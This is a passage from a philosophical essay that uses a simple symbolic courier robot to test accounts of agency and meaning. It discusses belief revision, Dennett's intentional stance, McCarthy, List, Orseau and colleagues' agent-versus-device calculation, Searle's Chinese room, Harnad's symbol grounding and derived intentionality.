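| Room A is cold | accepted | withdrawn | accepted |

The log entry undercuts the inference from the image to the conclusion about the door, so the robot withdraws that conclusion and any that depend on it. The technician's message undercuts the log entry, so the robot restores the two conclusions. Its rules for moving from images and reports to beliefs stay the same throughout, so it has recorded new information without learning anything.

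Belief revision, the study of how to restore consistency after a contradiction, includes cases closer to the border with learning. Suppose the robot has the rule "if the door is open, room A is cold", its camera finds that the door is open, and a colleague reports that room A is warm. The three are inconsistent, and logic does not determine which one to give up. The engineer might rank her own rules above colleagues' reports, and reports above the camera. The robot then drops "the door is open" and would resolve the same conflict the same way next time. If she ranks her rules lowest, the robot deletes the rule, which is learning because experience has caused a lasting change in its rules.

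OSCAR's design also includes learning. In one of Pollock's examples, a person compares a watch with a clock tower on several days and concludes that the watch is always three minutes ahead. An agent can use such generalisations to make inferences that its designer did not build in. But Pollock argues that it needs some built-in ways of inferring before it can learn any generalisations. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* defines learning more broadly, so that a system learns at the knowledge level if the description of what it knows changes over time. Under a literal reading of that definition, the courier would be learning whenever its camera detected that the door had moved.

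### Keeping beliefs and goals coherent

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues that being an agent takes more than having the right kinds of representations. Agents characteristically also have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent, so that one action doesn't undo what another is meant to achieve. Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. If the guest gave priority to food at one moment and reputation the next, they would make little progress towards either goal. Shea thinks that accounts of agency based on behaviour already require some coherence, since they ascribe goals from a stable pattern of behaviour. Accounts based on real internal representations, such as the symbolic view, have to add it as a separate requirement.

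Symbolic AI can give the courier much of the consistency among representations that Shea has in mind by using a truth maintenance system. This program records which statements support each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when it loses that support, much as STRIPS did with derived facts. It can also flag contradictions.

It does little for unity of purpose. Suppose the courier has a second goal, that the door be closed, and an action for closing it, and that it pursues whichever goal most recently became unmet. It opens the door to fetch the parcel, closes it because it is now open, then opens it again because the parcel is still in room B, and repeats this until its battery runs down. Its beliefs are true and consistent throughout.

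A better planner solves this by looking for one plan that achieves both goals, such as having the robot close the door after it brings the parcel back. Newell included a similar principle at the knowledge level, that an agent should prefer an action that serves two goals to an action that serves only one. When two goals cannot both be achieved, the planner also needs a stable ranking of them. It cannot resolve a tie between goals the way it would resolve a tie between beliefs. Pollock notes in *Rational Cognition* that equally good reasons for and against a belief call for suspending judgment, but a donkey that suspends judgment between two equally good bales of hay will starve, so it should pick one at random.

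So truth maintenance covers roughly the half of coherence that concerns belief, and the planner and its ranking of goals have to supply the rest. Neither requires learning, and Shea allows that engineers may build coherence into a system's architecture or produce it by training. The original courier has only one goal, so it has almost nothing to reconcile. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and thinks a system needs more of it as its ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex. The courier's simple arrangements may therefore be enough for such a simple agent.

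### What fixes the reference of the symbols

The inference to "room A is cold" would still be valid if "the door is open" meant that a tap was running and "room A is cold" meant that a bath was filling. Rules that preserve truth under every interpretation cannot determine which interpretation is correct. Newell concedes that the knowledge level assumes aboutness without explaining it, and he looks for the explanation in designation and the mechanisms that make it possible.

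For "the door is open", designation gives a plausible answer, since the camera and the gripper connect the sentence with the door. "Room A is cold" is a harder case, because the robot has no thermometer. If the engineer made it a goal, the robot would open the door and the room would become cold, so the robot can affect the temperature. But opening the door also lets in noise. If she had typed "room A is noisy" everywhere she typed "room A is cold", the robot would behave exactly as it does now. The sentence seems to be about temperature only because she meant it that way.

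Searle's Chinese room argument and the symbol grounding problem both start from this gap. A supporter of the symbolic view can try to close it by connecting a thermometer to the system, so that "room A is cold" appears when the sensor gets cold. But the sentence will also appear when somebody holds an ice cube against the sensor. To call that a false belief about the room, the supporter has to explain why the sentence is about the room rather than the sensor.

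## The view that being well explained as an agent is enough

An observer can often predict what a machine will do without knowing what, if anything, its symbols refer to. Dennett (1971) built an account of agency on this fact in *Intentional Systems*. He calls something an intentional system if people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it contains any sentences.

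### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's example is a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would use the laws of nature and the state of every component to trace the electricity through the machine until it printed a reply. This would work in principle but take far too much work to be practical. People mostly take the physical stance towards machines that have broken down or aren't plugged in.

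From the design stance, she predicts what the machine will do by working through the program's instructions and assuming that every part does its job, much as a typist expects a bell near the end of the line without knowing what the bell is made of. Her prediction fails if the machine malfunctions.

From the intentional stance, she also assumes that the machine is well designed for its purpose. She works out the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and predicts that the computer will make it. A weakness in the program can make this prediction wrong too, but she no longer needs to know the program. According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so treating them as rational opponents was the only method that worked.

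He thinks doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs are misplaced, because an opponent who prefers to talk about its "information store" will make the same predictions. But the information has to be available for use. A man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read does not possess its contents in the relevant sense. By the same standard, a file about cats that the courier robot's planner never opens gives the robot no beliefs about cats.

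All three stances work on the courier robot. When the draught shuts the door on it in room B, an engineer with a circuit diagram and enough time could take the physical stance and work out the gripper's next movement. With a printout of the program, she could take the design stance and do the planner's search by hand. A colleague who, like the observer at Newell's knowledge level, works only from the robot's goal and its need for an empty hand is taking the intentional stance. For Dennett, the choice between stances is practical, and the same person can switch between them without contradicting herself.

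### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, distinguishes when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine from when it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

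Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat can be legitimate without being very useful. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On this account, it has no beliefs about whether the heating is on or about its own beliefs. McCarthy admits that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, but he points out that thermostats with different mechanisms would share the same beliefs.

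Ascribing beliefs is more useful in a larger system. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, thinking about the thermostats' beliefs gave him two possibilities to check: the upstairs thermostat might mistakenly believe that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat might mistakenly believe that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; the actual cause was a stuck valve.

McCarthy also sets standards for the collection of ascribed beliefs as a whole. The collection should include the obvious consequences of its members, be as consistent as possible, and change sensibly in response to observations. Together with the machine's goals, it should explain what the machine does, and a smaller collection is better than a larger one that explains no more. This last standard rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. For a program that stores sentences and reasons from them, McCarthy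 hopes the standards will pick out the stored sentences as its beliefs, and says it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set met them equally well.

He did not expect that to happen often. He compares ascribing beliefs to breaking a cipher, where two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short. The courier's behaviour is like a very short message, because "room A is noisy" fits it as well as "room A is cold" does. Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine everything the robot believes.

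### Whether agency is only in the observer's eye

Under Dennett's 1971 definition, something counts as an intentional system only for a person who uses this method to explain or predict its behaviour. One objection is that the courier would then be an agent for the colleague but not for the engineer, and nothing would be an agent for a being who could calculate everything from physics.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replies that a pattern is there whether or not an observer chooses to look for it. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, even if nobody has found that description. He illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is on or off. At each tick, an off cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, an on cell with two or three neighbours on stays on, and every other cell is off. One arrangement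 of five cells, the glider, reappears every four ticks one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who has noticed this can predict where an undisturbed glider will be after 400 ticks without calculating the state of each cell.

Patterns in the Game of Life can also form a working computer that could play chess. An observer who knew only the rule for cells would have to update an enormous number of them to work out the computer's next move. An observer who recognised that the computer was playing chess could guess the move by looking for a good one. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would do far less calculation, and whether the shortcut works does not depend on her opinion.

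McCarthy had used the same grid to argue that the intentional stance would be necessary even with complete knowledge of physics. He imagined robots, made of Life cells, that know the rule and starting position of their whole world. They can simulate its history, but more slowly than it unfolds, so they never catch up with the present. He claimed, without proof, that a robot competing or cooperating with others would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them.

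On Dennett's reply, which beliefs a system has still depends partly on the observer. Two people can find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs is the real one. But his reply does answer the charge that anything could count as an agent, because ascribing a love of the ground to a falling stone doesn't make its fall any easier to calculate.

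### List's three conditions

List wants agency to depend even less on interpreters. In his version, the success of an intentional explanation is evidence that a system is an agent but isn't what makes it one, just as having a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. The evidence is especially good when the system can be explained only by mentioning agency.

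He also proposes to define AI by a system's cognitive and practical capacities, whatever technology produces them. On this definition, it doesn't matter that an engineer typed in the courier's rules or that those rules are symbolic.

List's test for free will has three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and causal control. The courier needs to meet only the first to be an intentional agent. But List argues that when we explain something as an agent, we already assume that it has options, so the other two conditions are also relevant to whether the courier is one.

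The courier robot's list of facts and its stored goal fit List's definitions of belief and desire. Whether it has intentional agency still depends on whether anyone has a good explanatory reason to describe it in these terms.

The system has *alternative possibilities* if different courses of action are open to it. On List's view, this can be true even though the planner is deterministic, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The complete state of the hardware may allow only one next action, while a description of the system as an agent allows several. Suppose the storeroom had two equally convenient doors. The courier's facts and goal would not determine which door it used, although the order in which the program tries its actions would. An option can also be one that the agent is unlikely to take. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, as his friends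 can predict, but he could order something else. In the same sense, the courier could leave room B without the parcel when standing beside it. It has less choice at the start of the errand, when opening the door is the only action whose preconditions hold.

Causal control requires that the system's intentional states make the difference to what it does. For List, this means that the action would not have happened without the state, and that with the state it would still have happened in similar circumstances. The courier easily meets this condition. It would not have opened the door without the goal "parcel in A", and with that goal it would have opened the door even if it had started a metre to the left with a fuller battery.

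*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) combines two criteria for agency and treats them as essentially equivalent: it is useful to describe the system in mental terms, and the system adapts robustly in a range of general environments. Ward cites Kenton and colleagues, who characterise agents as systems that adapt their behaviour to achieve their goals. The two criteria do not seem equivalent in the case of the courier robot. It is useful to say that the robot wants the parcel and believes the door is shut, but it adapts only to changes in the positions of doors and parcels.

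### Calculating whether something is an agent

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system and considers two hypotheses. If the system is a device, it follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. If it is an agent, it mostly takes the best actions for some goal. When the observer begins with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

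P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In their experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to whatever is directly in front of it and to its own last move, while an agent wants to reach one of the balloons.

Suppose, for example, that the triangle makes ten moves, each the single best move towards the blue balloon and none a good move towards any other balloon. Under the agent hypothesis, the probability of these moves is about 1/44. That is 1/4 for the choice of balloon multiplied by 1/11 for ten moves without a mistake, because the observer doesn't know beforehand how reliable the agent is.

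The probability of the route on the device hypothesis depends on the surroundings. If the ten moves occur in ten different situations, the observer cannot predict any of the reactions and gives each a probability of 1/4, so the whole route has a probability of about one in a million. The system is then almost certainly an agent. If all ten moves are instead the same reaction to the same situation, such as going straight on when the way is clear, the observer learns the rule as she watches. The probabilities rise from 1/4 to 2/5, 3/6 and eventually 10/13, and their product is 1/286. The probability that the system is an agent is then only 87 per cent. The triangle reaches the balloon just as efficiently in this case, but one simple reaction is enough to take it there.

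Orseau and colleagues report results as negative logarithms of these probabilities, so the hypothesis with the lower number explains the behaviour better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
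| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

Whether something is best explained as an agent depends on which goals the observer allows for. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The device hypothesis scored 64.49. The agent hypothesis scored 92.14 if the agent had to keep one goal and 30.30 if it could switch, so allowing the switch changed which hypothesis explained the route better.

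The calculation also ignores what is inside the system. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol, contains a neural network that can play well without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) adds that Lee could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do, although no structures in AlphaGo correspond to beliefs or desires. Someone who holds the symbolic view would look for such structures and be more impressed by the courier than by AlphaGo.

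Behaviour cannot settle whether a system is an agent unless the observer restricts the beliefs and goals she will ascribe. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) take a full account of how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs and ask whether those responses would be the best possible for some goal in some environment the system might believe it is in. For every deterministic system, there is a goal and a believed environment for which no other behaviour would do as well. (The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).) The observer can always ascribe the belief that doing anything else would immediately destroy all hope of success. For example, a lamp that never goes out can be described as a perfectly rational agent that believes it must stay lit. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an ascription would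 ever be useful, but say that their framework cannot yet rank ascriptions as better or worse.

They also found that beliefs inferred from behaviour may differ from what the evidence supports. For example, suppose a courier robot has to get at least one parcel to a customer. Its first attempt had a 90 per cent chance of success, and it cannot find out whether the parcel arrived. If it did, only the lift will work for a second parcel; if it was lost, only the stairs will. The robot should use the stairs, because the lift works only if the job is already done. To an observer, it behaves as if it were certain that the first parcel was lost, even though its memory may store the correct probability of 10 per cent.

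### When the program is short enough to read

The hardest problem for this view is that the courier's program is readable, so an engineer can predict the robot's every move from a short list of rules, without mentioning a belief or a desire. As long as nobody shuts the door again, the robot's world has only seven reachable states, and four rules cover them all. If the door is closed, the robot opens it. If the parcel is in room B, the robot goes there and picks it up. If the robot is holding the parcel, it takes it to room A and puts it down. If the parcel is in room A, the robot stops.

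List discusses two similar cases, a chess computer and a thermostat. He would ascribe free will only where treating the system as an agent that makes choices gives a clearly better explanation. One can describe the chess computer as a mechanism that turns each position into the next, and he thinks treating it as an agent would be over-interpretation. By that standard, the courier robot's agency seems to disappear when someone reads its program and return if she loses the printout, which is absurd if agency is a capacity of the robot.

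List's distinction between evidence of agency and agency itself removes the absurdity, since losing the printout changes only what the engineer knows. But the distinction also weakens the case against counting the courier as an agent. If needing to explain something as an agent is only a sign that it is one, reading the program is a more direct way to check. The engineer who reads it finds stored facts and a stored goal that jointly guide the robot's actions, and these are what List defines as beliefs and desires.

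McCarthy anticipated the problem and gave several reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when one has its complete listing. The listing doesn't show the program's state at a given moment. Simulating the program may take far too long, and no finite number of simulations can prove a general claim about what it will do. An account of its beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing, closer to what the designer had in mind, and more helpful for finding faults. He also warned that a useful concept such as deliberate action may "seem to vanish if examined too closely", because it has a definite meaning only within an approximate theory. For example, two ski instructors may disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees, and a film may settle the question. They rely on a shared theory of skiing, and a description of every particle on the slope would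 not help them.

These reasons are mostly about convenience, which is slight for a robot with two rooms and one parcel. But with ten rooms and five parcels, a list of reactions would need 1.5 million entries, and the engineer would need a new list for each of the 100,000 ways of assigning the parcels to rooms. The rules for opening, going, picking up and putting down would hardly change. In Dennett's terms, the description that mentions facts and a goal greatly compresses the robot's behaviour.

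The engineer could avoid the lists by citing the planner, which searches for actions that lead from the current facts to the goal, but then she would be mentioning the facts and the goal again. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the chess computer's original objective to state the rule it follows, we may not have eliminated the language of choice from the explanation. This applies to the courier when its goal varies from errand to errand, but not to the thermostat, because "turn the heating on below 19 degrees" is a complete rule that mentions no goal.

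Orseau and colleagues mention a formal result to the same effect. If the observer's list of possible devices includes every program, it includes one that consists of a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to the description. For an engineer who already has the planner, it adds nothing and the two descriptions are equally good, but by then they have the same content. Taking computing time into account, as Orseau and colleagues suggest, greatly weakens the result. Their test does not directly address the courier's case, because they leave out the design stance.

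A critic can still object that "goal" is only the engineer's label for a string of characters that stops the search when it appears in the list of facts. This objection doesn't depend on how long or readable the program is. Dennett would not be persuaded, since he thinks human meaning is derived as well.

Interpreting the courier as an agent does show how little it believes. Bridewell observes that when people know someone's plan, they can predict which objects and events will matter to that person, and that this may fail for a program whose "intentions" have only a narrow technical sense. A colleague who takes the intentional stance towards the courier might expect it to shut the door behind it to keep the office warm, or to look out for the cat, but it will do neither. Dennett advises revising the ascribed information and goals first, and giving up the assumption of rationality only if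 that fails. She can therefore keep treating the robot as rational by concluding that it has no information about cats and doesn't care about the cold. After enough corrections, she will have a short list of beliefs and one desire, which she could have copied from the program. Dennett called the rationality of his chess computer "pinched and artificial", and the courier's is even narrower.

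## The view that a program's symbols mean something only to people

If "parcel in A" is a goal only because the engineer calls it one, a critic can similarly argue that every other sentence in the courier robot's memory is about doors or parcels only because people take it to be. On this view, the robot's symbols have only derived intentionality, meaning that they are about things only because of how people interpret them, so the robot has no beliefs or intentions of its own.

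Dennett, who goes on to criticise this view, illustrates derived intentionality with an encyclopedia. It contains information about thousands of things, but only because people write and read it. Suppose somebody loads the text into a computer and turns the index into a program that answers typed questions. The program is still a tool for consulting the encyclopedia, even if a new user might think she was corresponding with an expert. People gave it its only goal, to answer correctly.

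The courier's sentences seemed to be more than a shopping list because they affect what the robot does without anybody reading them. But the entries in the computerised encyclopedia also affect what the program prints, and few people would conclude that the program means anything by them. Unlike the encyclopedia, the courier has a camera, wheels and a gripper, which connect some of its sentences with the things they describe. Much of the argument is about whether that connection is enough for the sentences to mean something to the robot itself.

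### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. He has no objection to weak AI, which uses computers to test theories about the mind. His main example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that detail isn't in the story. Schank's program can give the same answer because it stores general information about restaurants.

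Searle imagines doing the program's work himself, in Chinese, which he cannot read. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the characters by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the characters he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. His argument can be set out in six steps:

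1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the right program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
6. So the computer does not understand Chinese either.

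Searle supports the claim that the man doesn't understand Chinese by imagining that people also hand him stories and questions in English. The man's English answers are just as good as his Chinese ones, but he knows what the English words mean. Searle says the computer has no understanding at all, whereas he himself partly understands German. In his view, when people say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, they are extending their own intentionality to a tool that serves their purposes.

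Supporters of the *systems reply* say that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of this and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender might say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

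Searle's answer rests on the doubtful assumption that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. A laptop can run an imitation of a second computer, and the imitated computer can use a file that no other program on the laptop can read. So Searle has not ruled out that something in the man understands Chinese. But anyone who claims that something does still needs a reason. The good answers alone don't settle this, because the dispute is over whether they are enough for understanding. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) concludes that Searle has set the task of explaining how a whole system could understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not.

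The *robot reply* is to add cameras and other sensors, so that the symbols have causes in the world. According to *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025), Searle answers that the sensors supply "just more Chinese". Suppose a clerk in a basement does the courier's planning with coded cards. When the camera detects a closed door, a card marked K7 drops through a slot. Without knowing that there is a robot, the clerk looks up K7 in his rulebook and pushes a card marked M3 through another slot, which makes the gripper put the parcel down.

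The clerk's ignorance shows that the planning alone does not give K7 its meaning. But supporters of the robot reply think the meaning comes from the relation between the card, the camera and the door, and the clerk sees only the card. No single nerve cell in the engineer's brain knows about doors either. Searle would say that her brain has causal powers that produce intentionality, and that a machine with equal powers could think too. He denies only that running a program is enough to provide them.

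### Whether even the syntax belongs to the machine

The Chinese room argument assumes that a computer manipulates symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle later argued that this too depends on observers. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it, but a voltage in a circuit counts as a 0 or a 1 only because people treat it that way, and they could build an equivalent computer out of water pipes. On the standard definition of computation, he says, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure.

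Newell held almost the opposite view, that an arbitrary circuit has no description at the logic level, so whether a machine has one is a fact about the machine. The wall is a weak example against him because nobody can press a key on it and make its molecules move as WordStar would require, whereas the courier robot's memory and next step would have been different if its camera had detected an open door. Searle accepts that a definition of computation that included causal relations between a program's states could probably exclude the wall. But he insists that a physical state would still be computational only because somebody assigned it that role.

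The causal pattern in the courier doesn't depend on anyone's decision, though, and it explains why the robot opens the door. If observers decide only whether to call that pattern a "symbol", the symbolic view is only slightly weakened. It would be weakened more if people could divide the same circuit into symbols in several equally good ways, because nothing in the machine would then make one of them correct.

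### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself rather than depend on what people have in mind. He defines a symbol system as one that combines arbitrary tokens by their shapes, following explicit rules that are also stored as tokens. People must also be able to interpret the whole system consistently. The courier's planner fits this definition, but a thermostat doesn't, because its rule is not written down inside it.

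Harnad imagines a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. She looks up one string of characters, finds others, looks those up, and never reaches anything she understands. Learning a second language this way would be very hard. Codebreakers have managed something like it with ancient languages, but they already knew a language and a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks learning a first language this way would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces that task.

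McCarthy compared working out a machine's beliefs to breaking a cipher, which almost never has two solutions. But a codebreaker interprets the message using a language she already understands. Her success would show that the message can be interpreted in only one way, but not that it means anything to the courier carrying it.

Not every symbol needs its own connection to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that a reader can stop searching through the dictionary if they already know enough of the defining words in some other way. If the courier robot's symbols for doors and parcels had meaning, the robot could learn "blocked door" as "door with a parcel in front of it". "Room A is cold" is harder, because the robot has no thermometer. The engineer could define it as "the door is open", but then "cold" would mean no more to the robot than "open"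 does.

Harnad proposes to ground the elementary symbols in two kinds of sensory representation. An iconic representation is an internal copy of the sensory pattern an object produces, which lets a system tell two horses apart or judge how similar they are. A categorical representation of horses keeps only the features that reliably distinguish them from animals such as mules and donkeys, so the system can identify a horse. The word "horse" then names that category, and the system can combine it with other grounded words to form new descriptions. Harnad suggests neural networks as one natural way to learn the distinguishing features.

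### Connecting the door symbol to a camera

Suppose the courier's engineer writes the code for the camera herself. The door is green and everything visible beyond it is white. Her program checks the part of the image that shows the doorway. If more than half of the pixels there are green, it stores "door closed"; otherwise, it stores "door open".

Harnad criticises the idea of building a finished symbol system and then plugging it into sensors, because this underestimates how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to. But he allows that some feature detectors may be innate. He expects people to learn most of theirs because evolution could hardly have supplied detectors for all the categories they would need. An engineer whose robot uses one door can anticipate the need for that category. So on Harnad's account, writing the detector by hand does not by itself prevent it from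 grounding the symbol.

The quality of the detector matters more, because a green trolley in the doorway would also produce "door closed". She could improve the code by having it look for the door's edges and handle and check whether the door resists when the robot pushes it. The more kinds of evidence the program uses, the better the sentence tracks the door itself rather than a patch of green.

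Majkić (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption*, proposes robots that reason in a formal logic, and accepts that their symbols need sensorimotor grounding. The robot must be able to pick out the things its symbols refer to, and how it interacts with those things must fit the interpretation. The courier's "door closed" meets this standard fairly well, since the courier finds the door, opens it and goes through, but "Room A is cold" meets it poorly. Harnad would require more even for "door closed", because his design has no separate symbolic module, and the sensory representations also constrain how symbols combine. The courier's planner is a separate module and would work just as well if "door closed" were replaced with "K7".

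Suppose somebody hangs a green curtain across the open doorway. "Door closed" seems to be a mistake, but it could also be a correct report of green pixels. The engineer would call it a mistake because she wanted a door detector. If only her purpose makes it a mistake, the camera connects the sentence with the world, but she still has to decide which part of the world the sentence is about.

### Kripke on machines and rules

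In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke raises this difficulty about machines in general. Suppose the courier counts its deliveries, and after 255 the counter returns to 0. If the engineer wanted a running total, the counter has failed. If she wanted to know when each batch of 256 was complete, it works correctly, as a clock does when it goes from 12 to 1. The wiring is the same in both cases. Kripke concludes that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer had in mind and is not a property of the machine as a physical object.

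The same holds for which function a machine computes. An adding machine wears out after a finite number of sums, so its answers fit addition but also countless other functions that differ from addition only for numbers it never adds. It seems to count as an adding machine because its designer meant it to add.

But people also do only finitely many sums. Kripke invents a function called quus, which gives the same results as plus for every sum a person has done so far but different results for some others. Her past sums don't settle whether she meant plus or quus, and no designer can settle it for her. Kripke considers the answer that she knows directly what she means, and he seems sympathetic to it. But this answer only asserts that she means plus, without explaining what makes that true. A critic who uses Kripke's point against the courier needs that explanation, or the point will count against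 people too.

### From derived meaning to derived agency

The philosopher Don Berkich extends the distinction from meaning to action. If a person steers a robot by remote control, what the robot does is plainly her action. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* considers whether the same is true of a programmed robot that nobody is steering. In the paper's first example, a paranoid survivalist called Ted rigs up strings and pulleys so that his gun will fire at anyone who opens his door. If it kills the postman, the killing is obviously Ted's action, not the contraption's, and Ted belongs in a secure hospital.

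Ted then builds R2D3, an armed robot that compares faces with a database of friends and shoots everyone else. It adds a face to the database whenever Ted opens the door and talks to someone in a normal voice. One day the regular postman is ill, and R2D3, working exactly as designed, kills his substitute. Ted still belongs in hospital, and the robot belongs on the scrap heap. The general argument is:

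1. An agent must have original agency.
2. Anything that people have designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Nothing with only derived agency has original agency.
4. Every machine is designed and programmed.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

On this argument, a machine's behaviour comes from its design even when it surprises the designer. When the courier puts the parcel down to open the door, the engineer gets the credit, although she never thought of that manoeuvre. Training doesn't make the machine an agent either, because the agency then comes from whoever gave the rewards and punishments.

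The two cases support a conclusion about blame better than one about agency. If Ted had trained a guard dog to attack strangers, he would be to blame for the postman's injuries, but the dog would still have attacked him. So Ted's responsibility does not rule out that R2D3 acted.

Berkich (2018) takes a more moderate position in *Machine Intentions*. He argues that not everything a machine works with has to come from its programmer, because machines can also gather information with sensors, learn by trial and error, run programs that have evolved, and write new programs. He compares the overly narrow idea of programming, in which the programmer supplies everything, to a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into a notched disk. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, by contrast, received their destinations from mission control but mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich calls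 this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and says that further argument is needed to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

The original courier goes beyond the toy car in only one of these ways, by sensing. When a draught shuts the door, the courier's new plan depends on a fact that the engineer didn't type in, although she did type in the sentence that records the fact and the rules for using it.

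### Dennett's two-bitser

People are exempt from the argument about derived agency only because nobody designed them or directed their evolution. Dennett thinks this difference does not give them original intentionality. His example is a drinks machine with a device for detecting US quarters, which he calls a two-bitser. A quarter puts the device into a state, Q, which loosely means "quarter here now". Some worthless metal discs also produce Q, and this counts as a mistake only because the machine's owners want it to detect quarters.

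Somebody then ships the machine to Panama, where it cannot distinguish certain quarter-balboa coins from American quarters, because American mints strike both from the same metal stock. The new owner installs it to collect balboas. The state that meant "quarter here now" comes to mean "quarter-balboa here now", and American quarters now count as fakes, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

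Searle, Fodor and Kripke would accept all this about a drinks machine. Dennett's controversial claim is that people are no different in principle. Suppose somebody moves Jones, without his noticing, to a planet where another species looks exactly like horses. When he sees one, he takes it for a horse. Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about whether he has a false belief about horses or a true belief about the other species. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact.

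Dennett imagines a person who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect her. Because she will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may have to form alliances with other people's robots, and it may take up projects that she would have hated. Dennett argues that if the robot has no real goals because she built it to serve hers, then people have no real goals either. On the biologist Richard Dawkins's account, natural selection built people as survival machines for their genes, so human intentionality would also be derived, and from a process with no mind or foresight.

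Dennett accepts some unwelcome consequences of his view, including that people would have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean. He also accepts that if the evidence about function supports two interpretations equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. For example, when a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the signal from its eye could be interpreted as wrongly meaning "fly" or rightly meaning "dark moving spot".

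If this argument succeeds, a critic cannot deny that the courier has beliefs simply because its meanings are derived. The argument doesn't show that the courier has original intentionality.

### Non-derived content and Millikan's functions

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply to Dennett in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006). They find four claims in another of his essays: that humans lack original intentionality, that humans have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two kinds, and that original intentionality does not exist. They argue that he establishes none of these claims for the contents of thoughts. On their view, street signs and words get their content from thoughts, which do not get theirs from anything else that has content. If thoughts turned out to get their content from language, language would have non-derived content.

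Their reply shows that "derived" is ambiguous. The word "milk" on a shopping list gets its meaning from somebody's thought about milk, which already had a meaning. Natural selection has no thoughts, so it cannot pass on meaning in this way, though it may explain how human thoughts came to have content. The courier's sentence "door closed" did come from an engineer who was already thinking about a door. But that doesn't show that the sentence has content only because of her thought, since a camera and a gripper now also connect it with the door.

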